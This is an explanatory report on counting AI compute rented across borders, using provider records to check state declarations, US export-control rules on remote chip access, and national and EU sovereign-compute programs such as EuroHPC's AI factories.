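# Sovereign AI compute and the share of computing power rented across borders

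## How computing power is rented across borders and how to count it

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It comes from accelerators, chips built for the enormous number of multiplications and additions that AI requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Operators, the companies that run data centers or sell cloud service from them, house thousands of these chips and supply the power, cooling and network links. Because data centers are expensive to build, many AI developers rent time on the chips over the internet, which is called cloud computing. The largest sellers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have very large data centers in many countries and are called hyperscalers.

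Renting makes it harder to count AI compute by country, because a company in one country can rent chips located in a second from an operator headquartered in a third. The host state is where the chips are located, and the customer state is where the organization renting them has its headquarters. "Cross-border rental" can therefore mean renting from a foreign operator or renting chips located abroad, and a rental may meet only one of these definitions.

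Governments are now paying for national data centers, requiring some data to stay in the country and buying cloud services sold as "sovereign". Any of these could move computing away from foreign cloud companies. That would matter if states ever agreed to declare how much AI compute they have, because those companies' records would be one of the few outside checks on such a declaration. It is unclear whether the share of compute in those records is falling. The share can fall while the amount of compute in them grows, so the two need separate measures.

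### From order to invoice

Suppose a medical-imaging company in São Paulo wants to train a model on Nvidia's H100, an accelerator launched in 2023. It opens an account with an American hyperscaler and provides its legal name, billing address, tax number and bank details. It then chooses which cloud region, a cluster of linked data centers in one area, to rent machines in. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), listed the regions of six American and Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. Of the five regions in Brazil, only one offered GPUs, and the only model available there was the V100, from 2017. Outside the United States, they found the H100 only in the Netherlands. The company books 1,000 H100s there for 30 days.

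The Netherlands is now the host state, Brazil is the customer state and the operator is American, so the rental crosses a border in both senses. If the company had settled for the older chips in Brazil, the host state would have been Brazil, but the operator would still have been American.

While the job runs, the operator logs which machines the customer has and for how long, as well as power draw and network traffic. It does not normally look at the customer's code or data. At the end of the month, it multiplies 1,000 chips by 720 hours and bills for 720,000 accelerator-hours. At an invented price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the invoice is $2.16 million.

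The same billing lines can be used to estimate how much computation a customer performed. The estimate multiplies the chips' peak performance by the time the customer had them and by an assumed utilization, the fraction of the peak that real work achieves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls this method compute accounting. If each chip peaks at 10^15 operations a second, the São Paulo job could have performed at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. At 40% utilization, it would have performed roughly 10^24.

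Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the data on hardware and hours that determine their bills, but could falsify much of what they enter when they sign up. This assessment rests on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small providers, because no major provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing usage. A count by country relies on the sign-up data to assign compute to a state, so a shell company with a Lisbon address would move the São Paulo job into Portugal's total. Heim and colleagues suggest a remedy from banking, where firms investigate who ultimately owns a high-risk customer. It looks practical for the largest rentals, since few customers rent on that scale.

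### Two records of one transaction

Both the customer and the operator know how much computing power was rented. The customer's government could count that amount in a state declaration, which is a statement of the country's AI compute made under an agreement. The operator could give the same figure to an authority in a provider report.

Heim and colleagues proposed record-keeping as one of four roles for cloud companies in AI regulation. The other three were securing the infrastructure, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. The proposal focused on AI developers, whose reports about themselves are hard for a regulator to check. To check a government's report about itself, someone must also add up the usage of all customers from that state and compare the total with the state's declaration.

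Arms control has tried a similar approach for three decades. In 1991 the UN General Assembly established the Register of Conventional Arms, which asks every member state to report its exports and imports of major weapons each year. The exporter and importer report the same delivery, so their reports can be checked against each other.

The method is most useful when one side files nothing. Saudi Arabia submitted no return for 1992, so the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reconstructed one from the suppliers' filings, which included 262 armored vehicles from Canada, 175 artillery pieces from France and 50,328 rockets from Brazil. SIPRI's *Arms Watch* explained in 1993 that the result was realistic because public sources pointed to no other supplier. This was impossible for countries that bought from North Korea or South Africa, since neither had reported its exports.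 Reports from computing providers would have the same limit, since they can fill in for a customer state that doesn't report only if its suppliers do.

Exporters' and importers' reports have often failed to match. Of the 192 transfers in the register's first year, SIPRI could confirm 27% from both sides' reports. The two sides gave different numbers for 9%. In 38%, the partner took part in the register but left out the transfer, and in 27% the partner did not take part. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, found that 40 of the 96 exports it could check in the 1997 returns matched the importer's version. SIPRI (2015) looked at 50 cases in which both states had filed returns and found five exact matches. In 39 of the 50, one side had not listed the delivery.

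A mismatch between reports is weak evidence of cheating, though. The United States reported sending 492 tanks to Greece, and Greece reported receiving 347. Germany counted a submarine for South Korea as a 1992 export because the parties had signed the papers that year, but the South Korean navy did not commission it until 1993. SIPRI compared the returns with its own database and found that every discrepancy could be explained without deceit. Reports on rented compute would have their own sources of confusion, such as a booking that runs over the new year or chips that a customer reserves but never switches on. Resellers, who rent compute in bulk and rent it out to others, would be harder to account for. The UN form has separate columns for a weapon's state of origin and for any intermediate location, and a provider report would need something similar to show the final user.

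Perfect agreement between two records also deserves some suspicion, because the second record is useful only if the second party is independent. The Acronym Institute pointed out that when returns consistently match, the two governments may have agreed on the figures beforehand. Heim and colleagues see the same danger when a cloud company and an AI developer are partners or a single firm, since both profit from rapid development.

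Despite the register's faults, UNODA, the UN office that administers it, estimates that it captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade. SIPRI (2019) attributes this to the main exporters, which had reported in most years even as participation fell to record lows, especially among importers. This is the most hopeful part of the comparison for compute, because a handful of suppliers also dominate the cloud market. A check based on provider reports could work even if many customer states didn't report, provided that the big operators did.

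A legal duty to report appears to raise reporting rates, but many states still don't report. By the end of August 2022, 40 UN members, or 21%, had reported to the voluntary arms register for 2021, according to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Arms Trade Treaty obliges its parties to report, and 61% of the 115 states due to report their 2025 transfers had done so, according to Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026).

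### What no second party sees

The register covers transfers, so it doesn't count a tank that a state builds for itself. States may add their holdings and national production as background information, but UNIDIR counted only four that gave production figures for 2021. Licensed production, in which the buyer makes or assembles a foreign design at home, widens the gap. In SIPRI's data for 1992, it accounted for 42% of the armored combat vehicles that met the register's definitions. SIPRI noted that India, then the world's largest arms importer, left a substantial number of Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft out of its return for 2014 because they were produced under license.

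Compute that a state builds and runs for itself also leaves no invoice with a foreign operator, because nobody rents it out. The chip vendor has a record of the sale, and Heim and colleagues mention a registry of chip sales and transfers as a possible check on cloud companies themselves. Such a registry would show where chips went, but not who used them or for how long.

The check also covers some countries less well than others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are domestic operators for an American customer, so reports on foreign customers leave out everything it rents from them. The United States has the most compute on its soil, but it would be among the countries that provider reports cover least, unless foreign operators or a domestic reporting requirement filled the gap. Heim and colleagues recommended extending identity checks to domestic developers of the most advanced models, to improve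 safety at home.

### Four cells and three shares

A data center's location and its operator's nationality need to be treated separately because each gives a different government legal authority over the data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds for this authority. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory. Under the nationality principle, it can also make demands of its own companies when they act abroad, which would allow a government to collect records from its cloud companies' foreign data centers. In both cases, the results depend on enforcement and on the company's cooperation.

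Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, add the nationality of the chip vendor as a third layer. That layer matters for supply, but vendors do not bill for use, so it can stay out of the count here. Crossing soil with operator gives four cells for the compute of any customer state:

| | Foreign operator | Home operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign soil** | A | E |
| **Home soil** | B | D |

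The São Paulo company's booking in the Netherlands belongs in A. The same booking in an American hyperscaler's Brazilian region would be in B. A Brazilian university's own cluster in Brazil is in D, and so is time on a Brazilian cloud company's machines there. Cell E holds cases such as a Chinese developer that rents from Alibaba outside China. The letter C stands for the state's total:

C = A + B + D + E

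Three shares follow. The foreign-soil share is the part of the total that runs on chips in other countries:

foreign-soil share = (A + E) / C

The foreign-operator share is the part that foreign companies run, at home or abroad:

foreign-operator share = (A + B) / C

The visible share is the part that provider reports would show. Write a, b, d and e for the fraction of each cell that the reports cover, from 0 for none to 1 for all:

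visible share = (aA + bB + dD + eE) / C

If every foreign operator reports on all its customers from the state, a and b equal 1. For compute on home soil under a home operator, d is 0 because providers report on foreign customers. The fraction e is also normally 0 because, for example, Alibaba's Chinese customers are not foreign to Alibaba, whatever country the chips are in. It rises only if the host state demands records from operators on its own territory. In the ideal case, the visible share equals the foreign-operator share. If any foreign operator fails to report, the visible share is lower, by an amount that depends on what the law now requires of cloud companies.

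### A state that grows from 100 units to 300

Suppose a country triples its AI compute in a few years. It rents more from foreign companies, both at home and abroad, and also builds a lot of its own. It has no compute in cell E.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign operator, foreign soil (A) | 50 | 90 |
| Foreign operator, home soil (B) | 30 | 90 |
| Home operator, home soil (D) | 20 | 120 |
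| Total (C) | 100 | 300 |
| Foreign-soil share | 50% | 30% |
| Foreign-operator share | 80% | 60% |
| Amount under foreign operators | 80 | 180 |

Foreign companies run more than twice as much of the state's compute as before, but both shares fall by 20 percentage points because domestically run compute grew sixfold in the same period. An analyst would therefore need both the percentages and the foreign cloud companies' sales to describe the change correctly.

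A check on a state's declarations depends on how much compute goes unrecorded by anyone outside the state. Provider reports can prove that a declaration is too low, but never that it is complete. Even with full reporting, the state could at first have declared 80 units and hidden 20 without contradicting any operator. After the expansion, it could declare 180 and hide 120. The check is now much weaker, even though the recorded amount has more than doubled.

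The foreign-soil share is a poor guide to who operates the compute or how much of it provider reports can cover. If the state had left its own facilities at 20 units and got the rest of its growth from foreign-run data centers at home, A would have been 90, B 190 and D 20. The foreign-soil share would again be 30%, but the foreign-operator share would have risen to 93%, and provider reports could cover nearly everything. Bringing compute home reduces what the reports can cover only if the operator changes or stops reporting.

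That can happen without any chips moving. If foreign companies hand half of their home-soil business (45 of the 90 units in B) to local partners who do not report, the reports cover 90 units abroad and 45 at home. The visible share is then 135 out of 300, or 45%, and the state could hide the other 165 units. Some analysts would still call the partnered data centers foreign-run and keep the foreign-operator share at 60%. Others would treat the partner as the operator, move the 45 units to cell D and lower the foreign-operator share to 45%. The visible share is the same under either reading, so it is the safest of the three to argue from, though also the hardest to measure.

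### What the units can be

The units in the example could be accelerator-hours, processing performance or money, and the choice can reverse the result.

Accelerator-hours are the easiest to check, because operators already bill by them. But they count an hour on a V100 the same as an hour on an H100, which is far faster. If the 300 units above are accelerator-hours, and the state's own 120 run on chips with a third of the performance of the rented ones, then measuring by performance reduces the state's part to 40 units out of 220 and raises the foreign-operator share from 60% to 82%. Accelerator-hours also include time when a customer held a chip but left it idle.

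Measuring processing performance accounts for the age of the chips but introduces other errors. Real workloads do not reach the peak performance listed on a data sheet, so the result depends on the assumed utilization. Lehdonvirta and colleagues object more broadly to treating compute as a uniform commodity measured in operations, because a chip or system that excels at one kind of task can do badly at another. A national total that combines training clusters with machines suited to running trained models hides that difference.

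Spending is the most widely published measure of computing power and the least reliable. Richardson and colleagues used data center investment to estimate compute because most projects disclose neither chip numbers nor performance. They warn that bulk discounts make spending a poor guide to capacity, and that construction labor and imported equipment cost different amounts in different countries. Spending on state-built and rented compute is also hard to compare, because the first tends to appear as a construction budget, often covering several years and sometimes only announced, while the second appears as a yearly bill.

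The best provider report would list hours separately for each chip model. Operators already record hours and chip models for billing, and an analyst could convert them into performance. Outsiders rarely get this much detail, because hyperscalers keep the number of GPUs in each region confidential. Researchers count regions instead, which can be badly misleading. In the October 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, China had 27 GPU-equipped regions and the United States had 22, but eight American regions offered the H100 and no Chinese region did. Counts from different years are also hard to compare. The 2023 census found 101 GPU-equipped regions in 30 countries, and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that a follow-up study by the same researchers found 132 regions with accelerators in 33 countries. Part of that increase may come from covering nine cloud companies instead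 of six.

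## What cloud providers must report about foreign customers

Cloud companies already keep records that could be used to check a state's declaration, but none of the main US measures adopted or proposed since 2024 would require them to report how much compute each country's customers use. These measures aim more narrowly to keep China and other rivals from using advanced American chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those controls. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a license to buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in another country without a license, so the rental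 left no license record.

Five measures address this gap. The Commerce Department is the responsible authority in all of them.

| Measure | Status | Who reports | About whom | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and training reports (January 2024) | Proposal | American cloud companies | Foreign customers, especially those training large models | High for training reports, none for identity checks |
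| Remote Access Security Act | The House passed it in January 2026 | Nobody, unless later rules require it | Foreign users of controlled chips | None |
| Chip-license policy for China (January 2026) | In force | Companies applying to export chips | Remote users with ties to eight named places | None stated |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Bill | Cloud companies that choose to | Customers they suspect of misuse | None announced |
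| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | License applicants, and exporters using an exemption | Mainly data centers serving companies from China and other restricted places | 12 million units of processing performance for data centers |

### Proposals for American cloud companies

The January 2024 proposal came closest to requiring cloud providers to report on their foreign customers. It would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and require foreign resellers to do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department was to define such models in detail. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 training operations, about a hundred times as many as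 the São Paulo job used.

Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would have given a very incomplete count of the computing power rented across borders. A country whose companies rented thousands of chips to train smaller models, or to run finished ones, might never have appeared in a training report. The identity checks would have helped assign customers to the right country, but they would not have shown how much computing power each customer used.

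The plan was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind the training reports. An order from January 2021 still provided a basis for the identity checks. But by June 2026, members of Congress were trying to allow voluntary reporting, which suggests that cloud companies were not yet required to report.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26. According to the news agency IANS, in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect customers associated with US adversaries of misusing their services. Moolenaar said it would "require" companies to verify their users' identities, which doesn't fit the voluntary scheme that IANS describes.

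Reports of suspicion could not be used to calculate a national total, because they leave out every customer the company trusts. The bill is more relevant for the legal obstacle it is meant to remove. Its sponsors said that existing law prevents cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. If so, an American cloud company could not volunteer its customer records to help verify another state's declaration. It might be able to publish totals that identify no customers, but an inspector could not trace those to invoices. An agreement that relied on provider reports would probably need its own legislation.

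The Remote Access Security Act would instead let BIS apply export controls to the remote use of a chip as well as to its shipment. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill does not require a count of foreign customers, although BIS could attach reporting conditions to rules it made under the new power. According to Wiley's account of the law, the 2009 position remained in place until BIS issued its own rule in November 2026, so the bill had not changed the treatment of rentals by then.

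### Customer lists in chip-license applications

The Bureau of Industry and Security already asks for the names of some remote users when a company wants to sell chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. If an applicant meets a list of conditions, the bureau now reviews the application case by case instead of presuming it will refuse.

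Two of the conditions concern cloud customers. The applicant must certify that the recipient will screen its customers rigorously, so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and those whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places.

This gives BIS information that provider reports would normally miss. When a Chinese cloud company rents out H200s in China to Chinese customers, the compute belongs in cell D (home operator, home soil), but the license application would still list the customers and the number of chips. It would include much less information about how customers use the chips, because the applicant draws up the list before the chips arrive, presumably from what the Chinese buyer tells it. The condition applies only to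 chips that China imports under this policy. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result.

### The November 2026 rule

The broadest measure in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on American chips, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the same release.

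BIS restricted some rentals of computing power through its controls on chips, without declaring a rental to be an export. The rule applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another state under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews each application individually.

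The license requirement applies regardless of the operator's nationality. A Malaysian company and an American hyperscaler need the same license for their data centers in Johor if both use chips under US jurisdiction to serve large Chinese customers. BIS also considers the customer's ultimate parent, so it treats the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as Chinese. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This addresses the weakness that Heim and colleagues found in sign-up data, but only for customers from the restricted group.

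The rule also covers work on a restricted company's behalf. A customer from elsewhere is covered if it is known to be training a model for such a company, taking part in the training or supplying a model to it, according to *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Without this provision, a Chinese developer could hire a firm in another country to rent the chips under that firm's name.

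The rule can apply to a data center long after its chips arrive. If the data center begins supplying restricted companies above the threshold, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a license. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that this requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

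Data centers that already supplied such customers before the rule's publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change. As of December 2026, the license files are still incomplete even for the customers they are meant to cover.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. According to 日本時事新聞, the exemption depends on a report and applies only when the customer uses the compute for nothing else. It excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. Applying the exemption therefore requires knowing what the customer is running, but operators do not normally look at customers' code and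 may have to rely on the customer's word.

### How many chips make 12 million

The unit in the rule is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. US export rules calculate it as

TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and L is the length in bits of the numbers involved. The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Including the bit length makes chips with different number formats comparable, since a chip that works on 8-bit numbers can usually do about twice as many operations per second as it can on 16-bit ones.

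At 8 bits, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, so a data center needs 758 H100s to exceed the 12 million threshold. The São Paulo company's 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. Its booking does not bring the data center under the rule, but a Chinese customer's booking of that size in the Netherlands would.

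The number of chips needed to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP depends heavily on the chip model. A TPP of 4,800 is one of the levels at which US controls on advanced chips begin, and 日本時事新聞 points out that 2,500 chips at that level add up to 12 million. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough. If BIS doesn't change the threshold, the rule will apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve.

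TPP measures computing capacity, regardless of how long it is used. A Chinese company would exceed the threshold by renting 800 H100s for a day but not by renting 700 for a year. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 757 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly nine times the São Paulo job, without requiring a license under the threshold.

Operators might also try to divide a large customer's work among several sites, so the rule adds together the computing power of data centers that are linked, even if only digitally. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two data centers with 700 H100s each for the same Chinese customer would total 22.2 million TPP if linked, but neither would reach the threshold if they were separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that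 operators with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest.

The rule is less clear about whether to combine different customers' compute. Its introduction refers in one place to compute for "an entity" from the restricted group and elsewhere to compute for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s in one data center, each uses 7.9 million TPP, and together they use 15.8 million. Counting customers together would make providers report far more ordinary cloud business than counting them separately. Morrison Foerster lists the aggregation method among the issues that companies should raise in their comments.

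### Reports on chip shipments

The rule separately requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data center will have no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, as long as the shipment is reported.

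Accounts differ on who must file the reports. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt "as long as they file monthly reports", which would make the cloud company responsible. Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, and 日本時事新聞, citing the rule's text, also names the exporter. The exporter reading is better supported. Under either reading, a hyperscaler that ships its own servers to its own foreign data center would be responsible, because it is then the exporter. If a manufacturer ships the servers, the exporter reading would make the manufacturer responsible instead.

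日本時事新聞 lists the filing's contents: the names, addresses and telephone numbers of all parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination, and the product's name, classification and total processing performance (TPP). These details describe a delivery of chips. If a hyperscaler adds H100s to its Brazilian region, BIS can learn from these details that the chips went to Brazil, but not that a medical-imaging company in São Paulo rented them.

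The bureau's paperwork estimate also suggests that the reports will be short. The bureau expects the whole rule to add a net 970 reports a year, which would take 440 hours and cost $16,720. That is about 27 minutes per report, which is enough time to describe a shipment but hardly enough to account for a cloud region's customers and the hours they use.

The exemption could, however, affect who operates compute in the five countries. An American hyperscaler can bring chips into Brazil after meeting a reporting condition, while a Brazilian cloud company must wait for a license that BIS may refuse. If this discourages local companies from building, foreign companies will operate a larger share of Brazil's compute, which is the opposite of what sovereign-compute policy aims for. But without usage reports, provider reports would cover no more of Brazil's compute than before.

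### How much of a country's compute is on file

For most customer states, the law requires cloud providers to report almost nothing. French companies can rent any amount of compute from American hyperscalers without triggering a filing under the November rule, as long as they are not working for a restricted company. The reported fractions of cells A and B in the visible-share formula are then 0. In the example country that grew from 100 units of compute to 300, foreign operators would have billing records for 180 units by the end, but no authority would have a report on them. The country's visible share would be zero before and after the expansion.

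China is different because the November rule, which applies to the chips whatever the operator's nationality, can put large Chinese rentals on file in both cells A and E. In cell E, older controls also require a license to export advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. BIS maintains that existing controls also apply when a Chinese company is the main remote user and takes more than 50% of a data center's compute. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable.

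License files are still an imperfect substitute for provider reports. They record the capacity an operator wants to supply, and actual use may be much lower. The license requirement also discourages some of the rentals it would record, since operators can avoid applying by turning Chinese customers away or keeping them below the threshold of 758 H100s. Fewer applications could therefore mean that Chinese companies are renting less computing power abroad, or only that they are renting it in smaller amounts.

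The new license requirement does not seem to cover data centers on American soil. The rule refers to data centers "wherever located", but it applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. None of these happens to a chip that a cloud company installs and keeps in Virginia. The 2024 proposal and the Cloud Security Act are aimed at American cloud companies and would help address this gap.

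For state-owned machines, license files can serve as a partial version of the chip registry that Heim and colleagues mention. If a Brazilian university buys a cluster of H100s, the license application will show the buyer and the destination, which could help an inspector who suspects that Brazil has declared too few chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses worldwide, so BIS could have used it to collect purchase records from many more countries. BIS never enforced the requirement, and the November rule formally removed it.

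### Duties outside the United States

The EU's AI Act requires developers, rather than cloud providers, to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^25 operations. This applies whether the developer rented or owned the chips, so the Commission can learn of a large training run on a state's domestic compute that no foreign cloud provider would have recorded. But each notice covers only one model, and most cloud use involves no training on that scale.

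EU energy law comes closer to a record of capacity. It requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their electricity use, water use, and other data each year. Both domestic and foreign operators must report, which would help measure the compute on home soil that American records leave out. However, the figures cover the building and its equipment and do not break down use by the customer's nationality. They also combine AI accelerators with ordinary servers.

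China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to verify users' real identities for services such as internet access and messaging, but these checks do not measure how much compute customers from each country use. If a German company rents accelerators from Alibaba in Frankfurt, American license files may show how the chips got there and EU energy reports may show how much electricity the building used, but neither would show how many accelerator-hours to add to Germany's total.

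## National compute programs since 2024

When a government builds a data center and runs it through its own agencies or companies, the compute falls in cell D (home operator, home soil), where foreign cloud companies have nothing to report. How much these programs weaken provider reports depends on how much of the announced compute is running and whether its users would otherwise have rented from foreign companies.

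The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists national compute programs in its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which excludes the United States and China. To qualify, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a project must have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests and "material public investment in domestic compute, models, or data ecosystems".

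The August 2026 update covers 185 projects. About 109 of them (59%) are infrastructure, such as data centers, supercomputers and schemes that give users access to compute. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

The surge may already have leveled off at a high rate. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 51 new projects in the second half of 2025, of which 62%, or about 32, were infrastructure, and 41 in the first half of 2026, of which 80%, or about 33, were infrastructure. The infrastructure share rose because governments started fewer projects to build models and datasets.

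The number of projects is a poor measure of the amount of compute, because each project counts as one regardless of its size. One is Adastra2, an extension of a French research supercomputer with 112 AMD chips and a budget of €25 million. Another is a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion.

Investment is concentrated in fewer countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. But CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't separate them. The Abu Dhabi budget comes to as much as $885,000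 per accelerator, so it must pay for much more than accelerators.

### What a foreign partner supplies

More than three-fifths of the projects have at least one named foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no named foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. About half of the projects added since January have none.

This could mean that governments are relying less on foreign companies, or only that young projects have not yet chosen their suppliers. 1HealthAI, a $97 million supercomputing project in Spain, lists only Spanish and EU partners, and its entry lists the accelerators as "not specified". They will probably be American. CNAS finds Nvidia chips in 45% of all infrastructure projects and considers it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the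 near term.

The partner figures are also a poor measure of what provider reports could cover, because they include companies that only sell equipment. For example, Adastra2's two American partners, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, supplied the system, but a French public computing center runs it.

### Europe's AI factories

The EU's program runs through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with nearly 40 participating states. National computing centers house and run the machines. Since late 2024, EuroHPC has chosen 19 "AI factories", each combining a supercomputer with data storage, training and staff who help users. It has also chosen 13 "antennas", national offices that give local users remote access to an AI factory in another country.

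Published budgets for the EU's AI factories differ in what they cover. Data Center Dynamics put the first seven factories at €1.5 billion in EU and national money. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives €2.6 billion for all the factories and antennas, and around €10 billion for supercomputing and AI factories together from 2021 to 2027. The acquisition budgets in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), a January presentation, total €1.23 billion, of which the EU pays a little under half. That total excludes running costs and most of the new AI machines, but it is the closest of the four figures to a price for existing hardware.

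In January 2026, eight EuroHPC supercomputers were running with a total of 30,324 GPUs, ranging from Nvidia's A100 (launched in 2020) to the H200. Another 27,104 were due in three machines: JUPITER in Germany, Arrhenius in Sweden and Daedalus in Greece. All three have since arrived. EuroHPC JU inaugurated Arrhenius in September (EuroHPC JU, 2026) and Daedalus in October (EuroHPC JU, 2026). JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). If the three have the planned number of chips and no older machine has shut down, the network now has about 57,400 GPUs.

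Little of this comes from the AI factory program. EuroHPC JU ordered JUPITER, by far the largest of the three, before it selected the first AI factories. The original plan was to deploy five new supercomputers for them, in Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden, by the end of 2026. In January all five were still in procurement.

Germany's AI factory, HammerHAI in Stuttgart, got its contract in March (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In November it was still waiting for the hardware, according to *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* (Faye, 2026). *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the order for Finland's LUMI-AI only on August 31. While they wait for new machines, some AI factories let users work on older supercomputers.

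Official lists of finished machines can also include unfinished ones. In a July 2026 press release, EuroHPC counted France's Alice Recoque among the supercomputers it had "already deployed". The November release gives 2027 as the machine's expected date.

Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on these machines. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* advertises free computing power and support for small firms and startups. A small allocation for testing takes about two weeks, and AI research projects wait about a month for review. Ordinary large research projects wait four months, and the very largest wait six. Hyperscaler customers can often start the same day, so companies with a product to run have a good reason to keep renting.

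The average allocation is also modest. From December 2021 to January 2026, the network awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, or about 62,000 each (a node is one server). Even if every node had been a GPU node, which has nearly four GPUs on average, the average project would have received about 240,000 accelerator-hours, a third of the São Paulo company's booking.

When an Irish startup uses the AI factory in Luxembourg through an antenna, the compute belongs in cell A (foreign operator, foreign soil), but a free allocation produces no invoice. The award could serve as the record instead, because it lists the project and the hours. An agreement that required public computing centers to report their foreign users would provide an outside record of compute that cloud companies never see.

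### The gigafactories

The EU's larger plan is for up to seven "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum size as 75,000 accelerators at four of the sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, or 600,000 in total. That is more than ten times what the EuroHPC network has now. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reports that the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute, including what private companies run.

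None of Europe's planned AI gigafactories exists yet. EuroHPC JU had planned to invite bids in spring 2026 but did not do so until July 30. In November it moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 4, 2027, to give member states time to finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidding for the other lot closed on December 3. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects to pick the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months, which means the second half of 2028 if there are no further delays.

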